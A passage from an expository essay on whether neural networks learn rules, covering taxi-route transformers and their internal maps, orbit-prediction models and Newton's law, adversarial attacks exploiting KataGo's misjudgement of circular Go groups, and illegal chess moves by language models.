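| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Even the random-walk network failed half the compression tests. When the researchers compared continuations of only one turn, it passed them all.

The distinction scores are hard to interpret for the other two networks, because a driver with a perfect map would also score badly if she only ever took the shortest route. She would give almost no probability to a legal turn that led away from her destination, and the test would count that as a rejection. Poor compression scores are harder to explain this way, because she would plan the same route from a given corner however she had reached it.

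Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They sampled routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and added false streets to the real ones only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets that left in one direction and arrived from another, and many that would have to pass over nearby streets. As a control, they took correct routes and changed a turn in some of them to match the network's error rate. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, which suggested that the network's problem was worse than occasional mistakes in reproducing an accurate map.

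This control matches the network's error rate, but not the kind of errors it makes. Changing one turn leaves the rest of a route unchanged. But a network that loses track of the taxi's position may keep making turns that suit another intersection, and several of those turns may require streets that don't exist.

### Detours

A driver who knows the streets can recover from a detour. To test whether the network could, the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a route to the destination. The table shows the share of rides that were still valid.

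| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The 69% success rate overstates how well the network handled detours. Routes in the shortest-path training data average about 40 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about two-thirds of rides would have no detour. The network seems to have failed on nearly every ride that had one. The random-walk network did far better, although its success at the highest detour rate fell to 51% when the researchers chose the legal turn that it ranked lowest.

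The two versions of Othello-GPT also scored differently on these tests. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal at every rate of detours. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall. When the researchers replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones, only 5% of its games stayed legal.

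In both domains, the network trained on random behaviour had the more coherent model of what was legal. Strong players rarely make terrible legal moves, so their games contain little information about what the rules allow after such moves, whereas random players make them often. Training data meant to teach a network a rule, rather than how to act well within it, should therefore include legal behaviour that no expert would choose.

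The random datasets were also larger, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of randomness. The random Othello games far outnumbered the championship ones, and there were 91 million random walks compared with 2.9 million shortest paths. But the 31 million noisy shortest paths produced no better compression than the plain ones, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

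Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistency in language models solving seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified all three seats, but scored only 0.21 on compression because it could accept a further clue after one set of clues and reject it after another set that left the same seatings possible. The researchers tested this by asking the model questions, so some of the inconsistency may come from how it answers them.

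### Maha's right turns

Handling a detour is an example of robustness, which *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) defines as insensitivity to small changes in surrounding conditions. Yetman illustrates what robustness can and can't show with Maha, who is driving home along a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect their children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is. If she arrives home with the children, it is natural to conclude that she has a map, on her phone or in her head.

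But she could have tried every route until she found the school. Or taking every right turn might lead there from any starting point, and she might turn right out of habit when lost, without believing that it will get her to the school. Her behaviour then conforms to a rule that she does not represent. Failure is equally ambiguous, since a driver with a perfect map will not arrive if construction blocks every road.

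Blocking one of the right turns would show that Maha relies on a habit, because a driver with a map could find another route. Robustness to a change is therefore good evidence against a heuristic that depends on the changed condition. But Yetman points out that the right-turn habit is also robust over some range, since it works from many starting points as long as Maha stays in the same city and the roads are open. He concludes that no single hard limit on robustness applies everywhere, and that how much we should demand depends on the task and environment we want to explain.

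This fits the taxi results. The random-walk network handles detours at half its turns and struggles with detours at three-quarters, but no percentage in between separates using a trick from using a map. It is more useful to ask which changes should make no difference. For a driver who uses a map, the streets leading out of a corner are the same however she reached it. The compression test varies the route to the corner, so failing it is stronger evidence that the network lacks a map than failing after an arbitrary disturbance.

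Yetman's other conclusion is that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system has a representation, so researchers have to look inside it.

### A good map and a poor sense of place

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied the random-walk network, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity when the taxi was there and used the average as that intersection's pattern. At the best layer, matching activity to the nearest pattern correctly identified 99.6% of the intersections at least 90% of the time.

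They then tested whether the network used these patterns. In 200 scenes, they subtracted the pattern for the taxi's real position and added the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. The network chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position in 93% of scenes. It chose that turn in 8% of scenes when they added patterns for random intersections, and in none when they made no edit. Each pattern also favoured particular turns, which were exactly the legal ones for 99.4% of intersections.

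The network also encoded streets, though less reliably. When the researchers supplied the pattern for one intersection and a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets. The network also tracked the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this "goal compass", more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of trips of at least 18 moves that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

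Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network has a highly faithful map but sometimes misidentifies its position on it. The patterns for about 4,500 intersections share a space of roughly 244 dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens and noise increases, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the network then favours turns that are legal there. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so many of these errors still produce legal turns, and a test of legal turns will miss them.

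The random pairs used for the reconstructed map were a median of 32 moves apart, whereas typical training rides were 9 moves from their destination. More than half of the illegal moves came when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go, which made up only 0.1% of the training distribution. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because Vafa and colleagues report similarly incoherent maps for pairs drawn the same way as in training.

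The new study also changes what the compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the network's activity after both histories identified the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later, during the long continuations. When the researchers kept the same pairs of 12-move histories and changed only the destination, moving it farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

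We have good reason to call these errors slips, by the standard used for errors of grammar. Interference between overlapping patterns is a limit separate from the street layout, and errors are more common on rides that put more strain on it. When the researchers strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, but the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. This repair also supplies the taxi's position, which the network had to work out in the original test. Because the network only navigates, we can't check whether the same limit causes errors elsewhere.

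Whether the network knows the rule depends on which rule we mean. It has the rule for which turns each intersection allows, and the evidence from interventions is strong. But the rule for which complete sequences of turns are legal includes keeping track of where the taxi is, and the network only approximates this on long rides.

That defence does not apply to the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the first and 17.1% in the second, and the intersection patterns gave the correct set of legal turns for about a fifth. The earlier probes' accuracy of over 90% was an average over test routes, a less demanding measure. Both networks had a working goal compass. They seem to have learned which way to head without learning most of the streets, which would explain why a single detour was so damaging.

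### Training for a more coherent state

Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting the next step. A transformer can look back at the whole history each time, so this training does not directly encourage it to condense that history into one record of the current state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a training objective that does, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal state from only its current one and the next step. They prove that if both predictions are perfect, the internal state must contain everything in the history that is relevant to the future.

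Beckmann and colleagues tested this method on random walks, using two networks of the same size. With the extra objective, accuracy at reading where each street leads rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, but compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.56 and success with detours from 77.5% to 78.5%. Both networks were smaller than TaxiGPT but handled detours better than TaxiGPT, which had a success rate of 63.1%. TaxiGPT's map was about as good as theirs, but it lost track of its position more often.

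Another approach is to train a network to predict several steps ahead. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show that this can bring histories with a common future closer together, but can also create false connections. They trained a tiny model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When the model also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a link from A to D that appeared in neither route, because D, like C, leads to E. Their remedy compares the predicted internal states with those the network later reaches. They report more legal routes and greater robustness on the taxi data.

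### Accurate orbits, no law of gravity

Physics offers a stricter test of whether accurate prediction brings a rule with it, because one law can govern many different quantities. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

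F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the previous position.

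The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it further to output forces instead of positions. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a short formula that matched the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were nonsensical. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't include the distance.

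A planet's path around a much heavier sun barely depends on the planet's own mass, so no network could work out the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data, so that only the distance still varied. As a control, they also gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar examples, and the search then recovered Newton's formula for all five samples. The examples were therefore enough for a system that already had the right variables.

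In a small additional experiment, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and 10 of its 450 force values, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The models could have recited Newton's law if asked, so they probably failed because they did not recognise that it applied.

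### What a failure to transfer shows

The orbit network's failure is good evidence that its predictions did not come from Newton's law in a form it could easily reuse, but weaker evidence that it had no law at all. An astronomer who knew only Kepler's laws would predict orbits very accurately but not know how to calculate a force. We would say she knew a different rule, one that covers positions but not forces.

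Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence that a transformer can be in the astronomer's position, but only after they fixed a problem with the original network's input. That network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate which were neighbours. It learned their order from data only roughly, so points on a circle became a fuzzy cloud in its internal representation. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have learned a law that depends on them.

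Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs so that small prediction errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. They call the 100-position network Keplerian and the two-position network Newtonian.

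The label "Newtonian" is stronger than Liu and colleagues' evidence supports. Every sun in their data had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received as input. Vafa and colleagues' network had to handle suns of different masses. Liu and colleagues also used probes without interventions, so they did not show that either of their networks used the quantities the probes found.

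A failure to transfer can also result from how the further training works. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the network may learn a new way to get the answer without using what it already has. Success after a few examples is therefore stronger evidence than failure. Vafa and colleagues' Othello results show that transfer comes in degrees. Networks trained on the game tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves, so they were not relying on the full board. Yet training on the game still helped with new questions about the board. A transformer with that training learned to judge which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

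For orbits, a well-chosen edge case might be more informative than fine-tuning. Suppose a collision knocks a planet onto a new path around the same sun. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions could predict normally again once both positions came after the collision. A network that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions would make errors for much longer, because it would be mixing points from the old and new orbits. On undisturbed orbits, the network with the longer memory makes smaller errors, so someone choosing by ordinary accuracy would pick the one more likely to fail after a collision. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has found the underlying mechanism would cope better with unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this.

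## KataGo and circular groups: superhuman play with a persistent blind spot

The taxi networks made mistakes when researchers forced random detours on them. In a two-player game, an opponent can instead search for the moves that cause the worst mistakes. Researchers did this to KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any professional, and found that it often misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. A strong amateur has used this weakness to beat it repeatedly.

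### How groups live and die

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a block, and the empty points next to a block are its liberties. A player captures a block by filling its last liberty. Players may not fill the last liberty of their own block unless the move also captures opposing stones. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

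*A Local-Pattern Related Look-Up Table* (2022) calls blocks safe if the opponent can't capture them even by playing perfectly. The usual way to make a group of blocks safe is to give it two eyes, which are empty points that the group surrounds. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone in the first eye would have no liberties and capture nothing, so the move is illegal. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can capture it by filling every outside liberty and then the eye.

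Some eyes are false. An eye in the middle of the board has a stone on each of its four sides, and stones on the corner points join them together. Three corners are enough to keep the four stones in one block. If the opponent holds two corners, the four stones may belong to two separate blocks. The opponent can then fill the outside liberties of one block until the eye is its last liberty, forcing the owner to fill the eye or lose the block.

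David Wu, who created KataGo, says in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that counting an eye's corners is a useful heuristic with an exception. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of its corners, but this rule can fail for a group that loops back on itself. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, two blocks form a large loop and meet at two such eyes. Each block touches both eyes, so if the opponent plays in one eye, both blocks still have a liberty in the other. The move captures nothing and is therefore illegal. The group lives, although counting corners would suggest that it has no real eyes.

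### Rules of the game and what follows from them

The program around KataGo's network excludes illegal moves, so the network doesn't have to know which moves are legal. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, the network also receives some of the relevant facts as input, including which stones have one, two or three liberties and which moves would illegally repeat an earlier position. When KataGo misjudges a circular group, it therefore gets wrong a general truth about which groups live, which follows from the rules, but it doesn't break any of the rules themselves.

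Such a truth determines the correct answer for every group, including groups nobody has seen, so we can still ask whether a system knows it. But a player can know the rules of Go without knowing everything that follows from them. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) shows that, on boards of any size and with a compact description of the earlier moves, deciding who wins is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. We can't expect any player to judge every group correctly.

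Other consequences are much easier to work out. To find how many liberties a ring has, a player only has to count each empty point next to it once. A beginner can do this for a group of any shape, so the general difficulty of Go would not excuse a program that failed at it.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are most promising and who will win. The search plays out some of those moves, has the network evaluate the resulting positions, and revises the choice of move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself.

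KataGo is still formidable in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success for him.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary network to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network about any position but had no access to the weights. The researchers matched it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and finally against versions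 with more and more search.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, while some of the adversary's stones still stood in areas that would otherwise have counted as KataGo's territory. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the repaired version, and it learned to exploit KataGo's weakness with circular groups.

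This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. That estimate often drops sharply just one move before KataGo loses the ring.

The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 82% of 50 games at 1 million visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million, where one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo therefore lost most games even with about 2,400 times as much search as at 4,096 visits, so too little search can't be the main cause. These errors fail the test for a slip, which requires most errors to disappear when the supposed limit is lifted.

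The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out its attack without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used circular attacks against several other leading Go programs.

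### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether training could remove the weakness. The table shows how often a newly trained adversary won with a circular attack. The percentages also depend on how well each attack was trained, so they don't show that KataGo got worse between 2023 and 2024.

| Version attacked | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
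|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | 97% | – |
| May 2023 network, hand-made positions | 47% | – |
| December 2023 network, hand-made positions | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 network, hand-made positions | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer network | – | 78% |

KataGo's official defence was to train on the hand-made positions. From December 2022, 0.08% of its training games started from positions in which a circular attack was under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This defence worked very well against the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further and brought its win rate back to 47%. Tseng and colleagues later beat networks that had more than twice as much of this training.

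For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary with a moderate amount of search. The ninth adversary still won often, with rings around a small inner group. Training it took only 26% as much computing power as training the defended network.

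These new attacks looked much alike to people. The rings and the stones inside them varied, but Tseng and colleagues report that the differences barely affected how hard the attacks were for a person to stop. A person could stop three of the circular attacks they illustrate just by capturing the inner group before losing the ring, and another just by not filling her own last liberty. If KataGo had learned a general truth about rings from its training, new adversaries should have needed a different kind of attack, but most of the effective ones still used a ring.

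The third defence was a Go program that Tseng and colleagues built around a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. Each layer of a convolutional network calculates its values for a point on the board mainly from the points around it, whereas in a vision transformer any point can draw on information from any other within a single layer. The program played at about the level of the best professionals with 32,768 visits, but at 65,536 visits it lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played it before.

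Yan-Ru Ju, Tai-Lin Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In a test based on 24 of the original adversary's recorded games, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 23.9%, compared with 70.4% for a purely convolutional network. Because the test used recorded games, it doesn't show how well the network would hold up against an adversary trained to beat it. KataGo's official defence also looked strong until someone trained a new adversary against it.

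Tseng and colleagues found one effective attack that did not use a ring, and it is closer to a failure to handle a rule of the game. Most versions of Go have a superko rule, which forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but superko forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

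The network's input marks moves that superko forbids in the current position, and the program would block it from playing one. But the network doesn't account for a prohibition that will apply a few moves later. A person who could recite the superko rule but kept giving stones away like this would seem to know the rule's wording without seeing its implications. KataGo's mistake is odder, because Tseng and colleagues point out that giving the stones away would gain nothing even without superko.

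### Counting around a loop

The corner heuristic explains why a network might evaluate rings incorrectly, but it can't by itself explain the circular attack. A network that relied on the heuristic would classify some living rings as dead. In the attack, KataGo makes the opposite mistake and overrates a ring that is about to die.

Wu proposed a second mechanism in comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post. In a convolutional network, information travels from neighbour to neighbour, one step per layer. The network might therefore count a group's liberties by passing running totals along its stones. If a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one more liberty to its north, it passes a total of four to its western neighbour.

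This works for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, because each total eventually reaches an end. A ring has no end, so a total can return to its starting point and the network counts the same liberties again. Suppose a ring has 8 liberties and the stones surrounding it have 10, so the ring should lose a straightforward race to capture. After two trips around the loop, the network would count 16 liberties for the ring and predict that it would win.

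In another forum discussion, *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu (posting as lightvector) suggested that eyes could be overcounted in the same way. He had also tested other Go networks a couple of years before the attack and found that they had great trouble with circular groups. So the weakness was partly known, but nobody had turned it into a reliable way to win.

Wu's best evidence comes from positions he edited to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded. KataGo's misjudgement consistently disappeared in these positions. KataGo has no trouble with small loops, such as the stones around a single eye. This also fits his account, because a few layers can span such loops and they are extremely common in training. He estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so ordinary training does little to correct the error, as with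 rare carries in networks that add. Wu said he was over 70% confident in the general explanation but had no direct confirmation of the counting method.

He also described the fault as a choice between two concepts of a group's liberty count. One is the number of different empty points next to the group. The other is a sum that starts at one stone and adds the liberties of each neighbouring stone in turn, with a correction for points counted twice nearby. The two agree on nearly every group in normal play, but the sum is easier to compute because it needs no record of which points it has already counted. Programmers make the same mistake when they write a search of a road network and forget to mark the places already visited.

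If Wu is right, the original KataGo judged groups by a general method with a missing step, rather than by a patchwork of unrelated heuristics. The method gave the right count for any group without a large loop. Under the criterion for tacit knowledge, a single mechanism would then produce both the correct answers for those groups and the errors for groups with large loops. We could call this an incomplete rule or a different rule, as we could for a system that lacks the century exception for leap years.

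The transformer has the same weakness, which counts against part of this account because a transformer doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since an opponent with the same blind spot won't exploit it. Large rings are also rare in such games, which would affect both designs. The result shows that the error doesn't require a convolutional design, but it doesn't rule out double counting, because a transformer might also learn to add up liberties without tracking which ones it has included.

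### Activity in layer 26

Wang and colleagues looked for the fault inside the network by comparing its activity on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, so that the stones formed a complete ring in one position and a ring with a gap in the other. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 it differed strongly in a few channels, which are separate sets of values that a layer calculates for the whole board. The original network and a version trained on circular positions differed in a similar way in those channels.

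These channels therefore probably have something to do with how KataGo evaluates rings. But the comparison doesn't reveal what they represent, and Wang and colleagues present it as a lead for further work. To test Wu's account more directly, researchers could train a probe to read liberty counts from the network's activity on ordinary groups, then apply it to rings. If he is right, the probe's count should be too high for a closed ring and fall when removing a stone opens the ring. If the count is correct but KataGo still misjudges the ring, the fault must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how the network uses the count. Researchers could then change the count in the network and see whether KataGo's estimate of the winner changes too.

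### What later training has changed

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong. He credits the hand-made examples for this but considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network truly reliable on such positions. Even without rings, races to capture can involve shared liberties, eyes of different sizes and three or four groups at once. Wu expects some combination of these with a large enough ring will still defeat the network.

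When a newer version of KataGo makes an error in a complicated race around a ring, the cause might be the race itself, and KataGo could count correctly and still lose. Complexity doesn't explain the errors against the published attacks, though, because the amateur's answer to those was simple. The newer networks seem to have learned a lot about particular kinds of ring without learning a method that covers them all.

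KataGo's training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announces a later transformer version that analyzes games better and misreads complicated fights less often. Neither page reports a test on circular groups. Tseng and colleagues built a transformer that also had the weakness, so the switch to a transformer is, by itself, a poor reason to expect that the weakness is fixed.

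### Correction from a few examples

Wu contrasts KataGo with people, who can also misjudge a two-headed dragon when they first see one. People usually pick up the idea quickly once someone explains it, whereas a network seems to need examples of many variations. KataGo's site recorded about 314,000 new training games in one week in 2026. If three in every thousand started from circular positions, that would be over 900 such games a week.

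The comparison is not entirely fair. A person can be told the missing idea, for example that both blocks of the dragon touch both eyes, but KataGo can't take in an explanation. Its weights also don't change during a game, so it can't learn from a lost ring until someone trains it again. The evidence about people is also informal. Wu gives his impression as a player and programmer. Tseng and colleagues write that amateurs can defend correctly "virtually 100% of the time", reasoning that the right moves are easy to find. That is convincing for the positions they show, but scores from a group of amateurs would be better evidence.

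A person who corrects a mistake quickly may also have learned only a shortcut. Someone told to capture the inner group first could stop many of the known attacks without understanding why the ring was in danger. To test for this, someone could explain one ring to beginners, then show them larger rings, rings with different groups inside, and near-rings with a gap. Beginners who judged all of these correctly would have learned something general from the explanation, while any who treated the near-rings as rings would have learned to react to a shape.

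A system can know a rule without being able to correct its mistakes quickly. A network whose mechanism already handled every circular group would still know the rule after its developers froze its weights. Quick correction isn't sufficient either, since a student with an excellent memory could correct each answer after one example and still get the next unfamiliar case wrong. A player who wrongly thinks a large group is dead doesn't know at that moment that it is alive, even if she learns the truth a minute later.

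How far a correction spreads is more informative than how quickly it happens. If one example fixes a beginner's judgement of rings of every size, she probably already understood most of what she needed, such as liberties and connection. The revision test for speakers of Evans's hundred-sentence language is similar, since correcting one word there changes ten sentences. By the same test, the correction from KataGo's training spread only partway. It improved the network's judgement of most circular positions, but not of some rings that differ from them in ways a person would hardly notice.

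### Whether an adversary sets a fair standard

The circular adversary used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and it could query a frozen copy of KataGo without limit. No person has ever been tested this way. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter imagines attacking a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen with millions of queries, and doubts that winning with the resulting strategy would count as beating him. If we could copy a professional Go player and reset her memory after every game, an adversary would probably find ways to beat her too. A winning attack alone is therefore weak evidence that KataGo lacks something people have.

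That is a good objection to comparing win rates, but it doesn't do much to excuse KataGo's mistakes about rings. The correct judgment of a ring is the same whether the position arose by chance or took thousands of hours of computing to find. We can use an adversary to find difficult cases, then judge each one by what the rule requires and what kind of mistake the system made.

Tseng and colleagues define a standard along these lines. They imagine an all-knowing observer who chooses when a person of ordinary skill should take over from the program. A program is "human-robust" if there is no point at which that person would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. None of the defended Go programs met this standard. The standard somewhat favours the person, because being asked to take over hints that something is wrong. Tony Wang had no such hint when he beat the adversary over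 a whole game, though he was on the research team and presumably knew its trick.

How hard a failure is to find still helps predict how often it will occur. A player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games will rarely meet a ring it misjudges, but anyone relying on it to beat a stranger has to assume the stranger may have read about the attack. Scientific American quotes Wu as saying that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

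Testing that finds no failure is also limited evidence that there is none. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the version of KataGo with nine rounds of extra training when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The ninth adversary from the training rounds won 59% at 4,096 visits, so a tester who had trained only the new adversary might have wrongly concluded that more search solved the problem.

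## Legal chess moves: stating a rule and breaking it

Unlike KataGo, which runs inside a program that prevents illegal moves, a general-purpose language model plays chess by writing its move as text, so nothing prevents it from playing an illegal one. Such models can recite the rules of chess but sometimes propose moves that break them.

Apart from a few special moves, a chess move is legal if the piece moves in the way its type allows, no other piece blocks it, and the player's own king is not under attack afterwards. A player whose king is under attack is in check and must end the attack at once, which rules out most otherwise legal moves.

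### Familiar and random positions

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested models on 500 positions of each of three kinds. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the less familiar positions, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the start of a game and kept the results that were not in the database. For the random arrangements, they put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares and discarded illegal positions.

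Each model received the position as a line of letters and digits, in a standard notation called FEN, and had to recommend the best move. The table shows how often the recommended move was illegal.

| Model and setting | Familiar | Less familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
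| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT figures are for moves written as a starting square and a target square, and the other two rows are for moves in ordinary chess notation. Each model gave its move in both forms, and the pattern was the same in both.

The researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built around a neural network. It made no illegal moves, but it chooses only among legal ones, so this result is not evidence about what its network learned.

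### Slower, but not less compliant

Pleiss and colleagues consider the rise in illegal moves stronger evidence than the fall in the quality of legal ones. Good moves may be harder to find in a strange position, but the rules for legal moves are the same in every position, and checking them requires only a fixed procedure, not strategic judgement. They argue that an agent that has internalised the rules should become "slower, but not less rule-compliant" in unfamiliar positions.

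This criterion allows for the extra work of reading an odd position, but it doesn't excuse an error just because the case is unfamiliar. It is fair only to a system that can take more time to reason when a case is hard. At their lowest settings, the models had to answer with little or no reasoning, and a person who had one second to name a move from a line of letters and digits would also break the rules.

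GPT-5 with moderate reasoning used more tokens as positions became less familiar, averaging about 3,400 on a familiar position, 11,800 on a less familiar one and 17,000 on a random one. It met the criterion in the less familiar positions, where it made no illegal moves, but about one in eight of its moves in the random positions was illegal.

Claude's illegal-move rate of 72.0% partly reflects the format of the test. In 200 of the 500 random positions, Claude wrote out its reasoning before the required answer and reached the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens. The researchers counted nearly all of these answers as illegal moves, although an answer cut off before it names a move is not an illegal move. Excluding all 200 positions lowers the rate to 54.3%, which is still far above 2.2%, though the remaining 300 positions may be easier.

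There is little evidence about people, because nobody gave these positions to human players. Pleiss and colleagues rely on a 2023 study in which Reingold and Sheridan asked experts and novices to detect checks, with the pieces shown either as the usual symbols or as letters. The letters slowed people down, but both groups made errors less than 1% of the time. The study didn't vary how strangely the pieces were arranged, and detecting a check is only part of finding a legal move. People do make illegal moves in real games, especially when short of time, and the official laws of chess set penalties for them. Still, a club player with a board and plenty of time seems very unlikely to break the rules in one random position out of eight.

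### Moves that ignore a check

An appendix to the study suggests a more specific fault, which is failing to respond to check. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random arrangements, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with a check and 0.9% of those without one. In one example where White is in check, GPT-5 recommended a knight move that ignored the check when using minimal reasoning, and a legal but losing capture when using moderate reasoning.

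A player who knows how every piece moves but has never heard of check would make nearly all legal moves in familiar positions, but would break the rules about half the time in the random arrangements, even though he applied the same incomplete rule in both. A rise in illegal moves like the one in the table therefore doesn't show, by itself, that a system relies on memorised patterns and stops following the rules when a position looks strange. The random arrangements also test the rule about check, which the familiar positions hardly ever test, just as the year 2100 tests an exception to the leap-year rule that most years don't.

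Even in positions without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in the less familiar positions to 51.7% in the random ones, so its grasp of how the pieces move was also unreliable. But almost all the remaining errors by GPT-5 with moderate reasoning involve check, so it seems to have most of the rule and to apply one clause of it unreliably.

### Misreading the board

A model may also break a rule because it has misread the position. If it is wrong about which square a bishop is on, it can apply the rules correctly and still choose a move that is illegal on the actual board.

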